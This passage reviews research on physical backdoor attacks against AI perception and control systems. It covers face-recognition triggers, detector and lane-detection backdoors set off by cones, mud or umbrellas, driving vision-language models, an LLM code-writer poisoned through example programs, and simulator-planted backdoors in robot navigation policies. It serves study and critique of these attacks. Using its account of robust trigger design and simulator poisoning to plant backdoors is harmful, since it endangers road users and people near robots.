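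Sunglasses worked in 94% to 100% of test photographs across the three networks the team trained. The stickers, tattoos and bandana also stayed above 90% on all three. White tape reached 95% or more on two networks but only 81% on the third, an exception to the study's headline figure of 90% for six objects. Earrings did worst, at 58% to 85%. They also reduced accuracy on photographs of faces without a trigger, which fell from 100% to 63% on one network.

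The earrings failed because of their position rather than their size, since the tattoos were about as small and worked well. When the team edited the earrings onto different parts of the photographs, the attack weakened as they moved away from the centre of the face. The earrings worked 99% of the time on the face and 69% off it. Moving the sunglasses off the face lowered their success rate from 99% to 81%, and the bandana's fell from 98% to 72%. The networks had been built on face-recognition models, which rely mainly on features in the middle of the face, so an object at the edge had little influence on the result. For a robot, this suggests that a trigger is likely to work better in a part of the view that the proper task depends on, such as the lane ahead or the area around the gripper.

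The team also blurred, compressed and added noise to the test photographs without changing the training data. Sunglasses and the bandana, the two largest objects, often kept working as triggers after ordinary recognition had started to fail. With some smaller triggers, the attack declined at roughly the same rate as recognition. An owner therefore can't count on camera noise to disable a large trigger before it makes the system fail at its normal task.

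The most relevant result for physical triggers came from a smaller experiment, in which the team pasted pictures of sunglasses and bandanas onto training photographs and then tested the networks on people wearing real ones. The real objects worked about as well as the pasted ones, although the CIFAR-10 study casts doubt on whether triggers learned from images carry over to physical objects.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The face-recognition team shifted its training photographs by up to 10% of their width or height, rotated them by up to 30 degrees and mirrored them, which is a common way to enlarge a small dataset. The shift that broke the CIFAR-10 trigger was 6% to 9% of the image width, within the range used to train the face networks. Both studies fit the view that a trigger survives the kinds of variation present in training. They differ on what to expect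 by default, which depends on both the attacker and how the victim prepares the data.

The face photographs were also an easy test of viewpoint and distance. Most were well-lit headshots taken from the front, so the objects would have had a fairly constant size and angle. A robot approaching a cup from across a room gets much more variation in both.

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, trained traffic-sign detectors with a pasted blue square as the trigger, then tested them on pasted squares and on photographs of signs with a real square. Their own attack, which alters the training objective as well as the data, made the detectors miss signs in 93% to 98% of cases with the pasted square and 60% to 85% with the real one, depending on the detector. The photographs came from a separate dataset with different scenes, so the change of trigger may not explain the whole drop.

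Dunnett and colleagues also found that the usual way of counting success ignores whether the detector still reports the correct label. An older attack, BadDet, made one detector report the attacker's chosen label for 94% of the photographed signs, but the detector also reported the correct label for 99% of them, as a second detection on the same sign. Whether a car would act on the true or the false label depends on software that the test did not include.

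### Tests graded by angle and distance

In *Detector Collapse*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured how a physical trigger's success changes with camera position. Their backdoor disables an entire object detector, either by flooding its output with false objects or by making it miss the real ones. They divided angles from 15 to 165 degrees and distances from 1 to 5 metres into five regions each, and recorded 100 consecutive frames in each region. The table gives the share of frames in which the attack worked for three of their five triggers.

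| Trigger | Angle, from one side to the other | Distance, from near to far |
|---|---|---|
| Chessboard pattern | 17%, 67%, 93%, 66%, 15% | 54%, 83%, 32%, 5%, 0% |
| Fixed basketball picture | 15%, 55%, 95%, 60%, 14% | 54%, 90%, 40%, 5%, 0% |
| Real basketball, varied training | 58%, 85%, 92%, 86%, 60% | 54%, 96%, 98%, 87%, 41% |

From straight ahead, all three triggers worked in more than 90% of frames. The fixed patterns failed at steep angles, where a flat sheet looks very narrow, and they failed in every frame in the farthest region. In the nearest region, all three worked in only about 54% of frames.

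The experiment doesn't establish that everyday objects make better triggers than patterns. The fixed picture of a basketball did no better than the chessboard at steep angles or long range, so looking like a basketball isn't enough. The real ball also had the advantages of being round, which gives it almost the same outline from every side, and of having a detector trained on many different basketball pictures produced by an image generator. The experiment didn't test a printed pattern with equally varied training or a real ball with fixed training. The 100 frames from each region were also consecutive, so they are far from independent.

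*Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) tried to account for distance in training by scaling the trigger with the object it was attached to, so that a distant object carried a small trigger.

*CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) uses a spatial relation between two objects as the trigger. In the main example, a person holds an umbrella overhead, and the detector either labels the person as a stop sign or misses them. The rule compares the two objects' bounding boxes. The top of the person's box must lie between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box, and the person's left and right edges must lie within the umbrella's width. If both objects are at about the same distance, moving the camera back shrinks both boxes by the same factor, so the comparisons don't change. Changes in lighting don't affect the rule as long as the detector still finds both objects.

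The dataset already contained people under umbrellas, so the attack changed only the labels on 1.5% of the training images and left the images themselves unaltered. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee et al., 2022) had already shown that objects that appear together in public image collections can serve as triggers in this way.

Zhao and colleagues filmed six videos with a phone under indoor light, backlight, shade and strong sun, at distances of 1 to 17 metres and with the person turning in a full circle. Both kinds of attack worked on both detectors in at least 95% of frames in every video. In three more videos, where the umbrella moved around and the people or umbrellas changed, the rate stayed above 91%. *Detector Collapse* covered less than a third of this range of distances and had a drop in success rate that is almost absent here.

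These figures have limitations. The nine videos total less than five minutes, and their frames are no more independent than the basketball ones. The relation's boundary is also blurred. In one video, a detector mislabelled the person in 11% of frames that did not satisfy the rule, mostly when the umbrella was near the edge of the permitted position. Because the poisoned images were already photographs of real people with real umbrellas, the result shows only that the trigger survives a change from some physical objects to others.

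To a thermal camera, a trigger's appearance depends on temperature rather than lighting. A coloured pattern becomes a nearly uniform grey patch, so *Physical Backdoor* (Yin, Lou and colleagues, 2024) used an electrically heated sign next to parked cars. One detector learned to mistake cars for people when the sign was at 26.6 °C or below. It did so in 98% of cases in that range and in 6% at 36.8 °C or above. A detector trained to respond to the hot sign made the same mistake in 97% of cases when the sign was hot and 7% when it was cool.

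To make the backdoor this selective, Yin and colleagues had to add correctly labeled examples of the wrong temperature. When the poisoned images covered only the intended temperature range, triggers outside that range still worked more than half the time in digital tests. A backdoor can thus respond too broadly as well as too narrowly. The physical test of this selectivity took place in one parking lot at an air temperature of 32 °C, so it gives little idea of how the backdoor would behave on a cold night or with direct sun on the sign.

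### What carries over to control

A distant trigger covers few pixels whether the network outputs a label or a steering command, and a backdoor trained with the trigger at one size and position will probably be fragile in a policy too. The distances at which detectors respond are less likely to hold for policies. At 5 metres, the sheet in the pinhole example is 22 pixels wide in the full camera image but 3 pixels wide in the policy's 84-pixel input. A policy with such a small input may therefore stop responding to the trigger at a much shorter distance than a detector with the same camera.

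Using everyday objects as triggers may also have helped in *CIS-BA* because the detectors had already learned to recognise people and umbrellas before the attack, so the backdoor only had to link existing features. Vision-language-action models also start from networks trained on large image collections and may behave similarly. A small policy trained from scratch in a simulator might never have encountered a cup or an umbrella, so it would have to learn the object from the poisoned data alone.

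A faint trigger might only partly work on a control policy, turning the wheels by five degrees instead of twenty. A success rate over images doesn't measure this partial effect because it counts each label as either right or wrong. Whether five degrees matters depends on how long the turn lasts and what is beside the robot.

Movement can help the attacker, because a robot driving towards a trigger passes through many distances, and the trigger may need to work at only one of them. Suppose the policy responds when the sheet's width in the image is within 20% of the 16 pixels used in training. With the pinhole camera, this happens between about 1.14 and 0.76 metres from the sheet. A robot moving at 0.2 metres per second takes nearly two seconds to cover that stretch and, at ten commands per second, issues about 19 commands. At 2 metres per second, it issues about two.

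The triggered action then changes these numbers. If the planted behaviour is to stop, the robot halts while the trigger is at an effective size and position, so each new image can trigger the stop again. If the behaviour is to accelerate, the robot leaves the effective range sooner. None of the graded tests above could measure this, because the detector's output did not control the camera's movement.

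## From edited road images to objects on a real road

Most attempts to carry a trigger from edited images to real roads have targeted lane detectors, networks that find the lane lines in a camera image. Researchers digitally add an object to images in a public driving dataset as the trigger, train a detector on the dataset, then put the real object on or beside a road. Some tests check only the detector's output, while others let that output steer a vehicle.

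### From lane lines to steering

A lane detector returns each lane line as a list of points in the image. The detector and a steering controller together form a control policy, but the detector alone isn't one because it issues no commands. A common kind of controller finds the middle of the lane some distance ahead and steers towards that point.

A lane-detection error doesn't always take a car out of its lane. Several of the attacks below train the detector to report every line 60 pixels to one side of its true position. Suppose the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and the controller steers toward a point 10 metres ahead. At that distance, 60 pixels correspond to 60 centimetres, so the car settles 60 centimetres off centre. A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a 3.5-metre lane, has 85 centimetres to spare on each side, so this shift leaves it between the lines.

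The car also has to drive about 24 metres to move that far sideways. If the trigger is a cone 7 metres ahead, the car has moved only about 18 centimetres sideways when it reaches the cone. With a controller that aims 20 metres ahead, the same 60 pixels produce an error of 1.2 metres. That is enough to cross the line, but only if the trigger keeps working for long enough.

### One upright cone and one fallen cone

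*Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) presented the first physical backdoor attack on lane detection. The trigger is two traffic cones close together in the adjacent lane, near the lane line, one upright and one on its side. Single cones are common on roads, but the team found no such pair when they searched common traffic datasets.

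They poisoned 20 to 100 of the 3,626 training images (0.6% to 2.8%) in TuSimple, a dataset of highway recordings, by inserting the cones and redrawing the lane line so that it led into the next lane. They then trained four detectors of different designs.

Their introduction reports a success rate of about 96% on the dataset with less than 3% of the data poisoned. That number is hard to interpret because the team mainly measured how far the detected lane had rotated, and their appendix describes the conventional success rate as very low. They explain that the conventional rate covers every lane line in the image, while the attack bends only the lane the car is in. An earlier version of the paper gives accuracy figures that are easier to interpret. With 100 poisoned images, a detector called UltraFast was 96% accurate on ordinary images and 68% accurate on images with the cones. With only 20,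 it was 72% accurate on images with the cones.

For the road tests, Han and colleagues used a Baidu Apollo D-Kit, a development vehicle for self-driving software, and an unmanned ground vehicle from Weston Robot. They drove on a straight lane and a right-hand bend on a campus. The cones stood 7 metres ahead, which they give as the safe braking distance at 25 miles per hour. The attack also worked when the cones were closer. In the run they describe in most detail, the Weston vehicle's detector identified the right-hand bend as a left-hand one, and the vehicle turned left and hit the roadside trees.

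Real cones on a different road, seen through a different camera, can therefore trigger a backdoor learned from edited highway images and cause a crash. Han and colleagues don't report the number of runs, the speeds or a physical success rate, so how often this happens is unknown. They compared an unpoisoned detector with poisoned ones on the straight campus lane, and the errors grew with the number of poisoned images. The cones are therefore unlikely to have confused the detector without the poisoning.

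The crash came from a variant of the attack in which the detected lane line is wrong only beyond the cones. In the basic version, the line bends directly in front of the vehicle. A controller that steers toward a point short of the cones would therefore at first receive correct lane positions under the variant but wrong ones under the basic version.

### Mud in any shape and place

In *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued that a trigger with a fixed shape and position suits a still image better than a moving car. Their attack, BadLANE, uses mud as the trigger. They scattered 900 brown pixels in a random shape at a random place in each poisoned image, so that the detector would learn to respond to the amount of brown rather than an outline. They also poisoned images under simulated sun, shadow, rain and snow. The poisoning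 rate was 10%.

On edited TuSimple images, they compared mud with their own version of the cone attack. The table shows the share of lane points that fell within 20 pixels of where the attacker wanted them, for a detector called LaneATT.

| Change to the test images | Cones | Mud |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 94% |
| Trigger moved | 55% | 87% |
| Different viewpoint | 64% | 94% |
| Different size | 93% | 93% |
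| Sunlight | 51% | 92% |
| Shadow | 52% | 94% |
| Rain | 79% | 94% |
| Snow | 60% | 92% |

Moving the cones or adding sunlight seems to have disabled the backdoor almost completely, because a score of about 53% on this dataset probably means that the detector did not respond to the trigger. On another detector, PolyLaneNet, a backdoor with a white square as its trigger scored 52.6% with the square exactly as in training, and within half a point of that under all eight changes, so it had apparently never worked. A failed backdoor may still score this high because the metric gives credit for image rows that contain no lane.

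Mud did better because of how the team varied it, not just because of its colour. When they trained LaneATT with a brown square in a fixed place, the square's average score under changes of position, shape, viewpoint and size was 71%, compared with 92% for shapeless mud.

The physical test used a JetBot, a small open-source robot car, on an indoor model road. The backdoored LaneATT detected the lane lines, and a simple program steered the robot midway between them at 1 kilometre per hour. The attack counted as successful if the robot left its lane on a straight stretch. The team either placed A4-sized mud stickers at random on the road or dirtied up to 10% of the lens, and made 20 runs in each condition.

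| Runs in which the robot left its lane | Level camera, 100 lux | Camera tilted down 30°, 100 lux | Level camera, 1,000 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean road and lens | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Mud stickers | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Dirty lens | 17 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

This is the best-documented closed-loop test of a backdoored lane detector. The stickers raised lane departures from 4 in 60 to 55 in 60, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The difference in results between the stickers and a dirty lens is small enough to be due to chance. If it is real, one reason might be that dirt on a lens is badly out of focus and loses its colour and edges.

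The test did not include runs with an unpoisoned detector on the same muddy road, so some of the 55 departures may not have been caused by the backdoor. Mud can hide a lane line, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which dirty-looking road patterns misled unpoisoned detectors.

The conditions also favoured the attacker. An A4 sheet covers much more of a model road than of a real one, and the low speed let the camera take more pictures per metre. A camera that takes 20 pictures a second takes 72 per metre at 1 kilometre per hour, but between one and two per metre at 50 kilometres per hour.

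### Photographs of real cones

Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, used four real roads closed to traffic instead of a model road, but tested only the detector. Their attack, DBALD, uses an image generator to paint a cone or a patch of mud into 10% of the training images, at the spot where the detector's output is most sensitive. They photographed two kinds of real cones by day and night. On 100 photographs, the attack success rate was 57% against a poisoned LaneATT that had learned the 60-pixel shift. When they edited rain, blur or an obstruction into the same photographs, the rate fell to 45%, 48% and 49%, respectively. On a separate set of 50 photographs of real mud, the rate was 62%, but the sample was too small to show that mud works better than cones.

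Generated cones in CULane, a dataset that includes crowded city streets, scored 74% in normal conditions and 70% at night. The real cones scored 13 to 17 points lower. Liao and colleagues say they expected a drop because they had not retrained the detector on images from the physical setting.

Their measure of success gives this explanation some support. As with BadLANE, the rate counts lane points within 20 pixels of the attacker's target, which is the true position plus 60 pixels, so any ordinary mistake in finding the lane also counts against the attack. On CULane, the poisoned LaneATT placed 74.20% of points correctly without the trigger and 74.19% at the attacker's target with it, so the backdoor worked about as well as the detector itself allowed. Liao and colleagues don't report the detector's ordinary accuracy on the four unfamiliar roads, but if it was only 57%, a backdoor that responded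 to every cone would also score about 57%.

But the real cones also differed from the generated ones in shape, colour, size and position, and any of these differences could have weakened the trigger. Pasting generated cones into photographs of the same four roads would show whether the real cones or the roads and camera caused the drop. The cause would be the roads and camera if the score stayed at 57%, and the real cones if it rose to 74%.

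The real cones may even have had little effect. The description of the road test doesn't name the dataset used to train the detector. If it was TuSimple, where a failed attack scores about 53%, then 57% is barely higher. The comparison above assumes it was CULane, where a tiny mud trigger of 10 by 10 pixels scored 32%. The baseline there is lower, so 57% would be a clear effect. Testing the detector on photographs of the same roads without cones would have settled this.

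Liao and colleagues also ran their own versions of the two older attacks on CULane, where the cones outperformed BadLANE's mud by 64% to 54% on LaneATT with the 60-pixel shift. Mud did better on TuSimple only when the test conditions changed, so the two results are compatible, but they make it harder to say that mud is the better trigger in general.

Nobody steered a vehicle with the detector's output in these tests. With 57% of lane points in the wrong place, a car might leave its lane if the errors are concentrated near the cone, but the controller may average out much of the error if they are scattered along the approach.

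### Driving models that use language

Some driving systems use a vision-language model to decide what to do and conventional software to steer. Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, planted a backdoor in such a model so that it would recommend sudden acceleration or braking when a chosen object appeared. They used an image editor to add objects such as a balloon, a football or a traffic cone to 3,000 front-camera images from the driving dataset nuScenes, then trained the model on both the edited images and the originals.

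They then tested a backdoored LLaVA-1.5 model on photographs of real objects, some their own and some from the web. It recommended sudden acceleration for 92% of 100 photographs of people holding red balloons, slightly more than the 89.5% on edited test images. For cones and footballs, with 25 photographs each, the reported rates range from 65% to 92%. Two of the reported rates, 65% and 70%, are impossible with 25 photographs, so the exact rates for those objects are uncertain. The attack tended to fail in cluttered scenes, such as one with many bicycles.

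The balloon trigger worked as well in real images as in edited ones, unlike Liao and colleagues' cones. One likely reason is that LLaVA-1.5 could recognise balloons before the attack, just as the detectors could already recognise people and umbrellas. The task was also easier, because the model had to choose the attacker's recommendation, whereas a lane detector has to put dozens of points within 20 pixels of a target. Ni and colleagues didn't connect the model to a vehicle, so the test doesn't show how planning software would respond to advice to accelerate towards a pedestrian.

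Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, drove real vehicles, including a full-size one, but they introduced the backdoor through a language model that writes control programs. The model turns an instruction such as "Go straight slowly and stop behind the box" into a short program, working from example programs that the researchers had poisoned. When the instruction contained a word like "slowly", the model added a check to the program for a picture of a dog in a helmet, and the vehicle misbehaved if its camera detected that picture.

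A JetBot made 20 runs with the printed picture and 20 without it for each of three tasks. It failed at lane keeping in 100% of runs with the picture and 20% without it, at avoiding the vehicle in front in 90% and 25%, and at parking in 95% and 25%. The full-size test used a PIXLOOP-Hooke, a drivable electric chassis, on an enclosed road with cardboard boxes as obstacles. The vehicle hit the boxes in 8 of 10 runs with an A4 print of the dog and stopped in all 10 runs without it. If the print made no difference, the chance of all eight collisions falling in the ten runs with it would be about 1 in 2,800.

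The vehicle's recordings also show that the attack failed only when the software did not recognise the picture. The software recognised it in all eight runs that ended in a collision and missed it in the other two, which Liu, Zhou and colleagues attribute to distance and angle. In three of the eight collisions the vehicle started to brake, but only in the last half second.

The Hooke test shows that a camera on a full-size vehicle can detect an A4 sheet in time to cause a collision. But the program contains an explicit instruction to look for the picture, so these results provide little evidence about backdoors that a policy has learned from poisoned data.

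### Other vehicles as the trigger

A cone used as a roadside trigger affects every backdoored car that passes, and someone has to collect it afterwards. *FIGhost* (2025) notes these drawbacks of physical triggers and uses fluorescent ink on traffic signs instead. *MOBA* (2025) puts the trigger on the attacker's own car, using a material whose reflectance makes other vehicles' laser-based detectors miss the car. Both attacks target object recognition rather than steering.

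*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses the movements of other cars as the trigger. In the simplest pattern, two cars pass the victim at the same time, one on each side. In the others, one car passes while another overtakes, or one brakes suddenly while another overtakes. The attacker writes each pattern as a set of conditions, such as a car entering a certain area within a certain time window. A program then varies the cars' starting positions and speeds until a simulated drive meets the conditions. The backdoored policy responds to the trigger by suddenly turning left or braking.

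The trigger consists of positions over time, so it doesn't depend on the colour or lighting of a printed sheet. Chen and colleagues tested it in the driving simulator MetaDrive with policies trained on recorded drives, 10% of which were poisoned. When two cars passed together, the best-performing type of policy failed to reach its destination in all 100 test drives at each of three difficulty levels. The braking pattern was harder to learn, and on the hardest maps the policy failed in 56% of drives with that trigger and 21% without it. These figures measure how often the policy failed at its normal task, not how often it did what the attacker intended.

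The policy in these tests controls steering and throttle directly, which none of the backdoored networks in the physical tests above did. But the simulator gives it the car's speed, heading and processed information about the surroundings, rather than camera images or raw laser scans. A real car would have to detect both attackers, including while they are still behind it, and track them accurately enough to tell a coordinated pass from ordinary traffic. The attackers would also have to time the pass correctly on a road with other drivers.

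Without extra training, the backdoor was too easy to set off. The policy failed in every drive when only one car passed, just as it did with two. Chen and colleagues then added recorded drives that paired similar but incorrect patterns with normal driving by the victim, which cut the failures with one passing car to 11% or less. These patterns all missed the trigger conditions by a wide margin, so near misses may still activate the backdoor. On a real road, that tolerance could help the attacker, because position estimates and timing are never exact. It could also make the car swerve when two strangers happen to overtake it at nearly the same moment.

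## From a simulator to a physical robot

The lane-detection attacks started from photographs of real roads, whereas a policy trained in a simulator has never received real sensor data. Two studies have run backdoored simulator-trained policies on wheeled robots. Rathbun and colleagues hung a foam cross in front of robots with depth cameras. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Backdoor Attacks in Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, laid a printed patch on the floor in front of a TurtleBot3.

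### How a simulator can plant a backdoor

The person who writes a simulator decides what happens after each command, while the user usually writes the reward. Rathbun and colleagues showed that controlling what happens after each command is enough to plant a backdoor. Their attack, Daze, neither reads nor changes the rewards.

In about 1% of steps, the altered simulator adds the trigger to what the policy observes. If the policy responds with the attacker's target action, the simulator removes the trigger and lets the policy continue from the same state. If the policy responds with anything else, the simulator ignores the policy's commands for a while and moves the robot at random. The further the response was from the target action, the longer this lasts.

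Random driving nearly always earns less than competent driving. Suppose a robot near a junction can expect 150 more points if it stays in control, and 90 if it first spends a few steps moving at random (both numbers are invented). A policy that takes the target action with probability p can then expect

150p + 90(1 − p) = 90 + 60p

points. The total is highest at p = 1, so ordinary training pushes the policy towards taking the target action every time.

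Rathbun and colleagues proved that any policy that is optimal in the altered simulator takes the target action in every triggered state. They also proved that such a policy is optimal at the original task whenever the trigger is absent. The second result follows almost directly from the first, because a policy that always takes the target action when triggered never goes through the random spells.

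Both theorems assume that acting at random is always a mistake. Let V(s) be the reward that a policy can expect from state s, and Q(s, a) the reward it can expect if its first action there is a. Rathbun and colleagues call a policy reasonable if, in every state, V(s) is greater than the average of Q(s, a) over random actions. They assume that for every policy that isn't reasonable, there is a reasonable one with a higher V in all states. This assumption fails at a fork with two equally long paths, because choosing between them at random doesn't lower the expected reward. They argue that the attack should still work in such a task if the robot can later reach states where random commands do lower it.

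The proofs also assume that triggered states never coincide with ordinary ones, and that the policy is perfectly trained and has access to the full state. The robots had only depth images and finite training. More importantly for transfer, the theorems cover only the simulated trigger, δ(s), so they don't guarantee that the policy will respond to a piece of foam detected by a real sensor.

On hardware, the policy also gets into situations it never encountered in training. The altered simulator doesn't carry out the target action, so during training that action had no effect on later steps. A real robot does carry it out, and the trigger stays in view while the machine speeds up or turns. The behaviour continues only if each new observation activates the backdoor again.

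### The junction and the waiter

Rathbun and colleagues built two tasks, each in a simulator and in a real room. In "Intersection", one TurtleBot2 must wait for another to clear a junction before crossing it. The other robot pauses for a random time, then either drives straight across or turns right. The policy sets the speeds of the left and right wheels, and the attacker's target action is to drive both forward at full speed. In "Waiter", a Fetch robot, which has an arm on a wheeled base, carries a red ball on a plate to a table 3 metres away. Its policy sets forward speed and turning speed, and the target action is to accelerate while turning sharply left.

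Both policies take depth images shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. In simulation, the trigger was a small plus-shaped object in front of the camera, and its position, size and depth varied slightly. In the real rooms, the foam cross hung from the ceiling.

In the simulator, Daze's attack success rates were 92.3% at the junction and 93.2% on the waiter task. Each rate is the share of triggered observations for which the policy's command was within 0.2 of the target on a scale from −1 to 1, averaged over five training runs. Without the trigger, the poisoned policies earned 226.7 points at the junction, compared with 238.4 for unpoisoned policies, and 392.7 on the waiter task, compared with 441.3.

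Rathbun and colleagues' hardware evidence is a video and the distribution of speeds from two runs per task, one with the cross and one without, and they don't report a success rate. At the junction, the robot accelerated and hardly ever turned when the cross was present. In one of the filmed runs, it began to stop for the other robot, then drove on into it once the cross came into view. The Fetch robot balanced its ball all the way to the table without the cross, but when the cross was present it immediately spun left, hit a wall and dropped the ball. It drove forward at speed in both recorded runs, so only the turning distinguishes them.

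These recordings show that transfer is possible but give almost no information about how often it works. One success in one trial is compatible with any true success rate above about 21%, by the Wilson formula.

The team also didn't show how an unpoisoned policy reacts to the foam cross. This matters less at the junction, where the reward penalises getting close to the other robot. An unpoisoned policy that mistook the cross for an obstacle would be more likely to hold back than to drive at full speed into traffic. The waiter's sharp left turn is harder to interpret. The waiter's training reward included nothing about unexpected objects, so an unpoisoned policy might also have turned erratically.

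The rooms also helped the attack, because the real and simulated spaces were nearly the same size and flat walls around them kept background objects out of the images. An attacker who publishes a simulator for general use wouldn't know what a user's building looks like. But users who model their own building in the simulator would match the simulated space to the real one for the attacker.

### What depth images remove and add

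The colour and texture of the foam make little difference to a depth image. Most of the problems described earlier with printed triggers, such as overexposure and tinted lamps, don't arise. Depth images are also easier to simulate than photographs, because they require only the shapes in the room and the position of the camera. Rathbun and colleagues found that the real depth images were noisier than the simulated ones, but that this had little effect on how the policy performed.

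Lighting still has some influence because it can make the sensor fail. The team noticed that bright objects made the camera return zeros for whole sections of the image. If one of those sections covered part of the cross, the policy would receive a different shape.

Distance also changes both the apparent width of a depth trigger and its pixel values. A cross that is twice as far away looks half as wide, and its pixels have twice the value. A programmer can insert a shape with any combination of width and value into a simulated image, but a real shape can only have the combinations that its size allows. If a cross is as wide as the 20-centimetre square in the earlier pinhole example and has arms 5 centimetres thick, the arms are 3.6 pixels thick in the policy's input at 1 metre. At 3 metres they are just over one pixel thick, and the cross may look like a blob.

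A hanging object works as a trigger for only part of the route. The policy may return to normal once the robot has passed the object and the last image of it has left the policy's eight-image memory. In both tasks, the damage happened before then.

The attacker had another advantage compared with the TurtleBot3 experiment, because the two policies received only depth data and the cross appeared in that data.

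*Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) describes a related attack that uses a world model, a neural network that can generate training data for robots, instead of a hand-written simulator. The attacker places a trigger object in the demonstration scene and uses the world model to plant the backdoor in policies trained by imitation or reinforcement learning.

### A printed patch on the floor

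Huang and colleagues trained the policy for their attack, DGBA, in a widely used robot simulator called Gazebo. The simulated camera and laser scanner matched the robot's. The task is to drive from a fixed start to a goal without hitting obstacles. After training a clean policy, they continued for another 200 rounds with the trigger in 5% of the steps. They chose the steps that change the network most, which are those with the largest advantage, positive or negative. A step's advantage is the difference between the reward that followed it and the reward that the algorithm had predicted.

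A diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into images, generated many slightly different patches for this training. For the hardware test, the team printed one and placed it on the route in front of an obstacle. The attacker tried to make the robot turn left, turn right, drive straight at the obstacle or stop completely. The robot's standard navigation software, which limits speed, smooths the commands and brakes for obstacles, stayed on throughout.

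The team tested two training algorithms, PPO and TRPO, which use different methods to limit how much one update can change the policy. The rates below are shares of whole trials on the physical robot.

| Attack | PPO, goal reached without the patch | PPO, target behaviour with the patch | TRPO, goal reached without the patch | TRPO, target behaviour with the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | not reported | 93.4% | not reported |
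| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% | 11.9% |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 88.2% | 46.5% |
| DGBA | 89.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the generally lower attack rates under TRPO to its robustness against perturbations. This explanation doesn't fit TrojDRL, which did better with TRPO than with PPO.

Neither version of the paper states the number of trials, which limits what the table can show. If each attack had 20 trials, DGBA's lead over BadRL with PPO would be about 17 successes to 11, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. But the percentages suggest a much bigger experiment, because no number of trials up to 200, if the same for every attack, could produce 83.5%, 57.0%, 34.5% and 21.3%. The team either ran more than 200 triggered trials per attack, which would make the differences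 very convincing, or used unequal numbers of trials or some other way of averaging.

The table also has no attack rate for the clean policy, which matters because a robot that meets an obstacle has to go around it, so a clean policy will often turn left or right in front of the patch anyway. Suppose it turns left half the time and right half the time, and never stops or drives straight on. If an ordinary turn counted as the target behaviour, the clean policy would score 50% on each of the two turns and zero on the other two behaviours, for an average of 25%. That is higher than the SleeperNets result with PPO. DGBA's 83.5% is far too high to explain this way, but the lowest rates in the table may not reflect a working backdoor.

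### Why the older attacks did badly

In the first version of their paper, Huang and colleagues argue that the navigation software weakens the backdoor's effect on a physical robot, which they call "attenuation". The policy issues a command a, but the motors receive C(a), where C represents the speed limits, smoothing and collision avoidance. Attackers usually want abnormal movements, which C is designed to suppress.

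The later version, *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, attributes the problem to sensor inputs that an attacker can't control, chiefly the laser readings. A network that learned to respond to the patch together with certain laser readings may not respond when the readings differ. Timing adds to the variation. The camera delivers 22 to 24 images a second and the laser only about seven scans, so a new image can be paired with a scan that is a seventh of a second old. If the robot is turning at one radian per second, that scan is off by about eight degrees, close to the ten-degree spacing between readings.

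The first version already includes this second idea as a reason for training with many patches instead of one. It also describes TrojDRL's fixed pattern as vulnerable to changes in how the camera records it, which is a third possible cause.

The navigation software is a weak explanation for the older attacks' loss of success. It receives only commands, so it cannot distinguish DGBA from the older attacks if they issue the same ones. DGBA succeeded in 83.5% of trials with PPO, so the software passed on the target behaviours at least that often. If it treated all the attacks alike, the SleeperNets policy, which succeeded in 21.3% of trials, can have issued the right commands in at most 21.3/83.5, or about 26%, of them. The limit is 41% for TrojDRL and 68% for BadRL. Most of the loss for SleeperNets and TrojDRL would then have occurred before the commands reached the software.

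DGBA's training also gave it no obvious way to get past the software. The equations define success by the command the motors receive, but Huang and colleagues specify that the attacker can't access the software layer C, which they describe as absent in simulation. The diffusion model was trained only to reproduce patches from noise, with no term in its objective for what the robot does. Yet one of Huang and colleagues' photo sequences shows the robot driving into an obstacle with collision avoidance switched on, and a flat patch on the floor can't have hidden the obstacle from the laser. Rathbun and colleagues' TurtleBot2 also ran its commands through standard navigation software and still crashed, although they don't say whether collision avoidance was active.

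Smoothing could still have widened the gap between the attacks. Suppose that each executed turn is 80% of the previous one plus 20% of the new command. If the network commands a full left turn in every frame, the executed turn reaches 89% of full strength after ten frames. If it alternates between a full turn and driving straight, the executed turn levels off at about half strength. Smoothing therefore weakens a backdoor that responds in only some frames more than one that responds steadily. Even if this widened the gap, the underlying fault is still in how the network responds to the patch.

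The laser explanation is more plausible but incomplete. The simulated laser readings also varied during training, so a backdoor planted at many points along the route should work regardless of them. It would fail only if the poisoned steps covered too narrow a range of readings, or if the real readings differed from the simulated ones. BadRL's results slightly support the laser explanation. BadRL poisons moments when an attack would be harmful, which in this task are probably those near an obstacle, and the test patch lay in front of one. With PPO, BadRL clearly beat TrojDRL, but with TRPO the two performed almost equally well.

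Rathbun and colleagues' experiment is also consistent with the laser explanation, since the policies that transferred had no second sensor. But the two studies differ in too many other ways for comparing them to test that explanation. The patch's appearance also matters. When Huang and colleagues trained DGBA with one fixed patch instead of many, its success rate on the robot fell by about half.

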